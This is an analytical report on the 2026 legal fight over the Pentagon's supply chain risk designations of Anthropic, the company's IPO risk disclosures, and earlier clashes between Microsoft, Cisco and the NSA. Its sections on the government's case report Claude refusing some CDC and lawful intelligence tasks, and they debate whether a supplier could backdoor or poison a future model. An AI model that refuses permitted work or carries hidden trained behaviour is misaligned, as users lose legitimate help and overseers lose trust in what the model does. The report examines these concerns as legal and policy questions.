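| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
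| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

The analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had ordered the designation. Pentagon rules required the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael said that reorganizations had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain assessments, but Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had changed the rule. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, which made his role awkward. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

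### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument was that the law and an elected government, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. This was the basis for its demand that all lawful uses be allowed.

The government's second argument concerned its dependence on Anthropic. For example, intelligence officers might be using Claude to sort intercepted messages during an operation when the model refuses part of the task because it misclassifies the work as domestic surveillance. Even if the officers were acting lawfully, they could lose time, and they might not be able to tell whether the refusal came from a fault or from a limit that Anthropic had trained into the model. According to Lawfare, the government distrusted the company and worried about undisclosed guardrails.

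The Pentagon cited two incidents to support this concern. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a software vendor that supported the operation.

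The second incident caused "alarm" at the Pentagon and at the contractor supplying Anthropic's software, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. The California record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or thought the task was wrong. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

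These incidents give the Pentagon a sensible reason to choose another supplier, since a military that expects to depend on a model in combat does not have to wait until a refusal leads to deaths. The incidents are weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur, because Anthropic had helped to resolve the first problem and did not act to stop the operation in the second.

### The claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude

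In his memorandum, Michael treated Anthropic as a possible attacker on the military systems running Claude and called the company a "hostile party". He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. He also wrote that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, or could "drift" and become less reliable as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy. Ramasamy contradicted the memorandum, stating that the company cannot alter or switch off a deployed model. A deployed model also does not change by itself, so it cannot drift as Michael described. Testers check each replacement model with requests that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses.

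The government's claims narrowed as the lawsuit continued. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now relied on the risk of "model poisoning", in which a supplier secretly trains harmful behavior into a future version.

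Model poisoning is harder to rule out. Testers can try only some of the situations a model will meet, so a model trained to misbehave in a rare one could pass. But the government produced no evidence that its tests were inadequate and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found wrongdoing. The Pentagon also decides when a new version goes into use. As Lin noted, many other suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

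The government's case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on distrust of the company. Michael's evidence for that distrust included Anthropic's insistence on contract limits, the questions about the operation, and what he called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin's detailed account of the government's reasons covers the memorandum and Michael's later declarations but does not mention foreign employees at Anthropic. If the government raised their nationality elsewhere in its filings, she did not rely on it in her decision.

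### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking publicly about the limits of military AI, and the timing supports this. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms throughout its work for the Pentagon. During that time, the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and Anthropic's government customers praised Claude. The Pentagon recorded no concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute was public, and the orders came a day after Amodei's statement.

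The officials' statements also support it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", while Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations.

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its contract terms. On this view, the Pentagon would also have designated a company that refused the same terms in private.

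Lin was not persuaded, partly because government lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. She concluded that accepting the terms would not have saved the company from the designation. This inference is open to doubt, because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid it by signing.

The ultimatum undermines the sabotage claim. Anthropic would still have been able to poison a model after signing the contract, so if the Pentagon really feared sabotage, a signature should not have ended that fear. The ultimatum makes more sense as pressure to accept the terms. That leaves open how much of the punishment was for refusing and how much was for refusing in public.

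### The California injunction and judgment

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She wrote that the government's actions appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, nor did it stop the Pentagon from lawfully changing suppliers.

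By then, the government had retreated from Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Its lawyers acknowledged that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also accepted that the Section 3252 designation did not bar a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid this by other means. The General Services Administration, which buys products and services for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's technology on 3 April.

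Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic on 27 August by summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She gave three main reasons.

- Speech. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views on a matter of public concern.
- Fair procedure. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If officials had asked earlier, it could have corrected their mistake about its access to deployed models.
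- The statute. Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had also failed to explain why less drastic measures, such as ending the contract in the ordinary way, would not work.

She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also cleared agencies that had taken no action and rejected one of the claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps.

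### The rule in Umbehr

The speech ruling matters to other suppliers because companies have no general right to a government contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler claimed that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticized its governing board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, much as it protects public employees.

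The protection has limits, because the government needs some freedom to manage its business. A court first asks whether the contractor spoke about a matter of public concern and whether that speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. If both are true, the government can still win by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak, or that it would have done the same without the speech. Courts have applied this balancing test to refusals to award contracts and to terminations.

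Lin held that the government was not entitled to this leeway. Trump and Hegseth had gone beyond choosing a supplier by barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling private companies not to deal with it. In doing so, they used the government's power over the public, so the ordinary, stricter First Amendment test applied. She added that Anthropic would also have won under the balancing test, because the measures were far broader than the alleged risk could justify.

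At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no. Lin treated the question as already settled against the government. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could end a contract with a laboratory that had criticized it if it had legitimate reasons, but it could not punish the laboratory for the criticism to deter others.

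### The D.C. Circuit's decision and dissent

The second case began less favorably for Anthropic, with the D.C. Circuit refusing on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

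Two of the three judges sounded sympathetic to the Pentagon at the May hearing. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

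The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Katsas writing for the majority. The main issue was the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713. Anthropic argued that the word implies a bad motive because it follows sabotage and malicious changes in the statute's list. The majority disagreed, considering the effect on the product regardless of the supplier's reasons. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

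This reading allowed the majority to uphold the designation even though the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges also relied on tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure.

In her dissent, Henderson argued that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the passage. She distinguished a supplier that openly limits its product from one that secretly corrupts it. A customer can reject an open limit before buying, but may not discover sabotage until the product fails.

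The majority's reading could affect other suppliers because laboratories commonly train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs filters that can block requests on its Pentagon service, and a future defense secretary might describe these as manipulation too. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The ruling suggests these conditions may not be hard to meet when the Pentagon says it has lost trust in a supplier.

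### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings concern different designations. Lin decided that Anthropic was not the kind of "adversary" that Section 3252 covers, and the D.C. Circuit decided that the company was a "person" who could "manipulate" a product under Section 4713. The majority described Section 3252 as narrower, so a company can fall outside it and still be covered by Section 4713.

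Neither court's rulings bind the other. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from federal courts in California, and the D.C. Circuit reviews Section 4713 designations directly.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are easier to describe as punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain is. But both designations have the same date and arose from the same dispute. If Hegseth issued one to punish Anthropic's speech, it is hard to believe that speech played no part in the other. The D.C. Circuit could still uphold the designation before it if it found the security reasons sufficient on their own.

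Agencies are barred from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott or the Section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under Section 4713. Asianet Newsable's report that the California ruling kept the ban lifted is true only of the measures before Lin. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defense contractors to treat the Section 4713 designation as an active requirement.

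### The withdrawal of Claude

On 5 March, the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended around 1 September. It also told them to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense suppliers. Lin's injunction removed one legal basis for the withdrawal, but the other designation remained in force, and the Pentagon was free to change suppliers anyway.

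The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The clearest public statement that the military has finished replacing Claude is still the one Palantir's Shyam Sankar made in October. He was in a position to know, but Palantir had an interest in assuring customers that the change had gone smoothly.

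On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The government's separate appeal of Lin's March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### What Anthropic accused the government of

Anthropic objected to two uses of its model and then accused the government of unlawful retaliation, but not of breaking into its systems or trying to steal its model weights. In his January essay, Amodei wrote of "AI abuses within democracies", a warning about what a government might do with AI it already has.

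The dispute gave Anthropic more reason to treat the US government as a possible threat in its security planning. The government threatened to use its legal powers rather than to break into Anthropic's systems, but the threats showed how badly it wanted something the company had refused.

Anthropic continued to work with the government despite the dispute. It briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, before making it available outside the company in April. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA began deploying the model that month. This suggests that neither side regarded the other as an enemy in every setting. It does not prove that Anthropic trusts the NSA, since a laboratory can give a customer access to a model while guarding the weights.

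The lawsuit also shows the risk of criticizing a military customer in public. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage debate about dangerous uses of the technology, and she agreed that those actions would deter an ordinary speaker. Publicly naming the NSA as a possible intruder would be a more serious accusation than any Anthropic made. Lin's judgment would give a laboratory grounds to sue if the Pentagon retaliated, but the D.C. Circuit's decision makes winning uncertain.

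## What the dispute cost Anthropic and what investors were told

The Pentagon contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Some of its biggest customers also work for the military, as do several of the companies that rent computers to it. Anthropic gave its fullest account of these risks in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, three months after being designated a supply chain risk, and published the prospectus on 26 October.

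### Less than one percent of revenue

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters story, carried by Mint, on a draft of the prospectus. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. If the 1 percent refers to that year, Anthropic earned less than $46 million from all its government contracts, under a quarter of the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

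The table compares that ceiling with Anthropic's revenue as the company grew. Annualized revenue is a short period's sales scaled up to a full year. The May 2026 figure comes from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The last row is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

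| Measure of revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | 4.3% |
| Annualized, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | 2.2% |
| Annualized, May 2026 | Over $47 billion | 0.4% |
| Annualized, third quarter of 2026 | About $68 billion | 0.3% |

By the third quarter, the contract's ceiling equaled little more than one day of Anthropic's sales. Even that ceiling overstates the loss, because the Pentagon had legally committed only about $2 million when it signed.

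However, the 1 percent figure may understate how much of Anthropic's income depended on the military, directly or through contractors. Soldiers and intelligence officers first used Claude on classified networks as customers of Palantir, and Anthropic may count Palantir's payments as commercial revenue.

### Customers and suppliers that work for the military

Anthropic claimed much larger losses in court than losing the contract alone would cause. In its March 2026 complaint, the company said that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of near-term revenue at risk. Its finance chief told the court that the loss for the year could reach several billion dollars. Anthropic made both estimates in the weeks when contractors had reason to take Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company literally. It was also seeking an injunction, so it had to show that it faced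 serious harm.

Anthropic's customer list makes the claims plausible. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times. If they spent equal amounts, each spent more than $500 million that year, over twice the Pentagon contract's ceiling. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, lists SpaceX and Microsoft among Anthropic's large customers. The Pentagon has cleared both companies to supply its classified networks, so both would have had much to lose by defying Hegseth.

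Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers was a greater risk than the loss of a replaceable customer that buys 1 percent of its output. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the order as Hegseth wrote it, Anthropic could have lost many of the computers it needs to train Claude and run it for customers.

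Suppliers still made large, multiyear deals with Anthropic after the designation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Between May and October, it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business, under terms that run into 2029. By then a judge had suspended Hegseth's order.

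Some of these companies also own part of Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the share offering price. A boycott would have forced these two companies, which are among the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, to damage their own investments, so they had a strong reason to resist it. A smaller laboratory without such shareholders could not count on the same help.

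### The export restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to the models.

While Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the restrictions, the Pentagon announced on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

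That timing is poor evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the restrictions. A different department imposed them, and the Pentagon's comments came afterward. Mythos's cybersecurity abilities could also have worried officials regardless of Anthropic's contract terms. Anthropic's prospectus lists both episodes as examples of government action that could hurt its business, but listing them together does not show that one led to the other.

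The government did not need the model weights, or even a contract, to impose the restrictions that interrupted sales of two products worldwide. No security measure could prevent this form of pressure. Anthropic warned investors that it could happen again.

### Revenue after the designation

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and third-quarter revenue was 47 percent above the second quarter's. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was just $1.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*.

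Much of this money came from customers using Claude to write software, and few of them would have cared about the Pentagon's opinion. Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of some recent Claude models, problems with Fable's data retention rules, a strong rival model from OpenAI and possibly the season. These explanations are his own judgment, but they concern product quality and competition.

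The $104 billion net loss that the press reported for Anthropic's first nine months of 2026 came mainly from its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), which became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. The dispute had little to do with that loss. Anthropic's ordinary business made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

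Parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. The founders wrote in the prospectus that the company already worked with the federal government, many states and US allies in areas including child services, cybersecurity and "intelligence collection", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). On 27 October, the day after it published the prospectus, Anthropic reached a purchasing agreement covering civilian agencies. A laboratory can evidently lose the Pentagon's business and keep other federal customers, at least once a court has suspended a presidential order to stop using its products.

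### The US government among the risks

In its prospectus, Anthropic recounts the president's order to stop using its models, the designation, the June export restrictions and the Pentagon's suggestion that it might invoke the Defense Production Act. The company says that keeping the limits has cost it revenue, and that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the order and the designation. In securities law, a material loss is one that would matter to a reasonable investor. Losing the Pentagon agreement alone would hardly qualify, so the warning must mainly concern other customers.

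Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" even if it wins in court. Anthropic also warns that customers may delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A bank's lawyers, for example, might want the right to cancel if the government broadens the ban. Such a clause would cost Anthropic nothing at signing, but it would make future revenue less certain.

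Anthropic has also warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring reprisals. The Greek news site Newsbeast, drawing on Politico, lists possible consequences including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting employees. Anthropic did not name President Trump in the warning. The visa decisions could weaken a research team without any dispute over a product.

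Nolan also lists possible nationalization as a political risk, alongside the fight with the Pentagon. Nationalization means the state takes ownership of a company, usually with compensation. It would be the most complete way to compel a laboratory, since the government would acquire the weights, the computers and the authority to direct the staff who know how to use them. Shareholders would worry mostly about how much they were paid for their shares.

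Anthropic's prospectus also warns that intruders could gain access to information about its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These intruders could include nation-states, groups they sponsor and insiders. Someone might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, or an outsider might pressure an employee to hand over data. CBS News mentions no country in connection with theft. Anthropic does name China when discussing misuse, citing a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code in 2025 to attack about 30 targets.

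According to these accounts, the prospectus explicitly describes the US government as a commercial, legal and political risk. It includes the government as a security risk only implicitly, under the general term "nation-states".

A prospectus is a better test of a company's candor than a voluntary safety framework, because investors can sue over a misleading omission. But a company can largely meet its duty to disclose with general wording. If the NSA stole Claude's weights, Anthropic could point out that it had warned of theft by nation-states. Specifying that these include the United States would add little legal protection and could start another dispute with the government.

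Anthropic probably omitted the risk of a break-in by an American agency because it was still hypothetical, whereas the legal and commercial threats had already happened in public. Lawyers drafting a risk section tend to start with events that a plaintiff could later say the company knew about. Timidity alone is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic was willing to tell investors that officials might enforce rules selectively against it.

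The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus is more guarded in its criticism of governments than Amodei was in January, when he wrote about AI abuses within democracies. The founders warn that "authoritarian governments may use AI to create high-tech surveillance states" and propose cooperation with "free societies" in response. Alex Randall, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology and a former adviser to the British defense ministry, objected that the danger is not confined to foreign dictatorships. The same prospectus supports his point, because the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon explicitly covers domestic surveillance.

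### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its own prospectus before it listed in June. According to Mint, the company told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, and that it could lose existing work and new opportunities if those relationships deteriorated. Such warnings are routine for a government contractor.

SpaceX fears losing the government as a customer it depends on, while Anthropic has already lost most of its military business and worries about the government's influence over everyone else. SpaceX's warning to shareholders gives its managers one more reason to keep xAI from naming the NSA as a possible intruder. However, SpaceX's dependence on the government did not stop it from signing a contract worth billions with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a risk.

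OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed a confidential draft in June, according to the Los Angeles Times, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that it may list as early as 2027. One source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion by October. The $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract would equal 0.4 percent of that revenue, about the same share as Anthropic's contract in May. The contract's value therefore does little to explain why OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hope of larger contracts, or a wish to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, would better explain it.

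### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 24 days after it published its warnings. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Technology companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

Press reports of Anthropic's value range from $1.1 trillion to more than $2 trillion because they use different share prices and count different shares. The fully diluted value includes stock the company has promised to employees but not yet issued. The table combines figures from The Tech Portal, The Paypers and *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

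| Point in time | Price per share | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83 | About $1.1 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Highest price, 19 November | $115 | Up to $1.5 trillion | Just over $2 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | About $1.3 trillion | About $1.8 trillion |

Investors paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed, although the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the designations less than two months earlier. They clearly did not regard the dispute as fatal, but we cannot tell from the price whether they thought it harmless, because it also reflects their views on competition and computing costs, and general nervousness about AI shares.

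The new shareholders have little say in whether Anthropic keeps its limits on military use. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. If another refusal cost the company money, public shareholders could sell their shares but not outvote the founders. That makes Anthropic better able to accept such a loss than a company whose investors can replace its managers.

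### What a boom can hide

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost the contract and still raised a record sum. The refusal may still have cost it a lot of revenue, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown otherwise. If the dispute reduced revenue by $3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would have taken in about $36 billion without it, instead of $33 billion. Growth would have looked very fast in either case.

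The same treatment would hurt a slower-growing business much more. If a supplier with $1 billion in annual revenue lost the $300 million that came from the Pentagon, and its other sales grew by 10 percent a year, it would need almost four years to get back to $1 billion. By comparison, Anthropic earned $300 million in less than two days in the third quarter.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the harshest measure the government attempted, lasted less than a month, so it did not show whether Anthropic's business could survive a longer one. The company has since taken on obligations that would make a longer ban more dangerous. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but much of its spending is fixed, while most of its revenue depends on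 how much customers use Claude from month to month.

The commercial evidence also concerns only the refusal of contract terms, so another laboratory cannot use Anthropic's sales and share price to estimate the commercial cost of accusing an American agency of trying to steal its models.

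## Earlier suppliers that resisted their own government

Older technology companies have come closer than any AI laboratory to publicly accusing an American intelligence agency. Microsoft and Cisco, both suppliers to the US government, objected after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's methods. Qwest, a telephone company, privately refused an NSA request, and its former chief executive later claimed that the government had punished the company. Meta, which did not depend on military sales, linked a covert propaganda network to people associated with the US military.

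The U.S. government may withhold contracts from a supplier that resists it, and foreign customers may leave a supplier that seems too close to it.

### Microsoft and "government snooping"

In the fall of 2013, newspapers reported that governments were copying customers' data, without warrants, as it traveled between technology companies' data centers. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, responded on 4 December in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* (2013), writing that such snooping "potentially now constitutes an 'advanced persistent threat'". The CMMC rule later used the same term for the most capable attacker it covers.

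Smith referred to "some governments" without naming the NSA, made his warning conditional on the reports being true, and said Microsoft had no direct evidence of unauthorized government access to customers' data. The press still understood that he meant the NSA, and eWeek's *Microsoft Vows to Combat Government Cyber-Spying* treated the statement as comparing the agency to the most aggressive attackers companies face online.

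Microsoft's technical measures addressed the interception newspapers had described. It planned to encrypt customers' content by the end of 2014 as it traveled to and from the company and between its data centers. It also promised perfect forward secrecy, which gives each connection its own temporary key, so an agency that had recorded years of traffic and then obtained Microsoft's long-term key could not use it to read the recordings. Microsoft would also encrypt the content it stored, though Smith gave no date. Developers running their own services on its cloud could choose whether to do the same.

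Microsoft could still decrypt much of what it held if a court ordered it to. Smith accepted this, and said the aim was to make governments use "legal process rather than technological brute force". He promised that Microsoft would tell business and government customers about demands for their data, challenge in court any order that forbade it to do so, and object when a government demanded data stored in another country.

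Microsoft kept the last promise by fighting a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016, but in 2018 Congress passed a law that allowed such warrants to reach data abroad. Microsoft's protection against legal orders therefore depended on Congress, although the company could encrypt its cables without anyone's permission.

Smith also used the statement to address customers, offering government customers centers in Europe, the Americas and Asia where they could examine Microsoft's source code for back doors. A foreign ministry would have had good reason to accept the offer when deciding whether to keep using Windows.

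There is no public sign that the US government punished Microsoft for resisting it. In February 2016, Microsoft announced that the Pentagon would move four million computers to Windows 10. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019 for JEDI, a cloud contract with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, but canceled it in 2021 after a legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle won places on a replacement contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

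The later awards are weak evidence about 2013, because officials and needs had changed by the time they were made. The Windows decision is closer in time, but replacing an operating system on millions of machines would have been slow and expensive for the Pentagon. Microsoft also had allies. Eight technology companies raised concerns about surveillance with President Obama and Congress in December 2013, according to ITPro's *Cisco berates US government over router tampering*, and the government could hardly have stopped buying from all of them.

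### Cisco's intercepted equipment

Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct traffic through computer networks. In May 2014, a book based on Snowden's documents included photographs that appeared to show NSA technicians working on Cisco equipment. Hesseldahl (2014) noted in *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* that nobody had independently verified the photographs and that Cisco had not been accused of cooperating.

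NSA staff diverted packages on their way to customers, installed implants that gave the agency access, and sent the packages on. The agency called this "supply chain interdiction", and an NSA slide described it as one of the "most productive operations" of its hacking division, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*.

According to an NSA document quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015), the agency put a beacon in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. Several months later the beacon contacted the NSA, and the agency found that the equipment also carried traffic for the country's mobile network, which the agency had never been able to access. The quoted passage does not identify the manufacturer.

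Cisco objected more directly than Microsoft had. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to Obama about the photographs on 15 May 2014. "We simply cannot operate this way," he wrote (quoted in Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). Chambers asked for "rules of the road" that would protect national security while letting companies deliver products customers could trust. Like Smith, he was careful to write that the damage would follow "if these allegations are true".

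The letter became public only when journalists obtained it, but Chambers then defended it in person. He told reporters at a Cisco conference that countries should agree not to "mess with the supply chain", according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014). Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, wrote that the company obeyed American export laws and should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. He also denied that Cisco worked with any government to weaken its products.

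That denial helps explain why Cisco was willing to speak. The reported operation used Cisco's products to spy on the company's customers, and foreign buyers could have taken silence as an admission that Cisco had helped.

Cisco also changed how it delivered some equipment. In March 2015, its security chief, John Stewart, said the company would ship especially worried customers' orders to addresses unconnected to them. An agency that wanted one bank's router would then not know which package to open and would "have to target all of them", as The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) quotes him. Some customers avoided shipping by collecting their equipment from a distributor.

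Stewart promised only that this would make selective interception harder, and it probably did. Cisco had searched its own routers for NSA implants and found none, but it did not know what one would look like. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that false addresses would be useless if the NSA had access to Cisco's customer records or could tamper with equipment at the factory.

### Cisco's sales abroad

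Cisco's foreign business suffered during this period, but the steepest reported drop came before the photographs appeared. In the quarter ending in October 2013, orders fell by 30 percent in Russia, 25 percent in Brazil, and 18 percent each in China, India and Mexico, according to *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future than thriving in it* (Kelleher, 2013). Customers had known about Snowden's first disclosures since June, but they did not yet know about the packages.

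Cisco's recent trouble also had other causes. Emerging economies were slowing, and IBM had also reported lower revenue from them. China may have been retaliating for American limits on equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Goldman Sachs attributed about two-thirds of the trouble to Cisco itself and one-third to the world economy.

When an analyst asked about the NSA on that quarter's earnings call, Chambers said that concern about the agency was affecting business in China but was not a major factor across emerging markets. Rob Lloyd, another executive, said the effect was not material, though it was causing customers to pause and reconsider. The true effect may have been larger, since executives talking to investors have reason to play down a problem they cannot fix. Chambers had reason to emphasize the effect six months later, when he wanted Obama to act.

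Cisco's annual figures do not show whether distrust of American equipment was the main cause of its falling revenue. Its *2014 Annual Report* gives revenue of $47.1 billion for the year ending in July 2014, down 3 percent. Revenue fell by 5 percent in Asia, 3 percent in the Americas and 2 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If distrust had been the main cause, revenue should have fallen more in Europe than in the Americas, but the figure for the Americas includes the slump in Brazil and Mexico.

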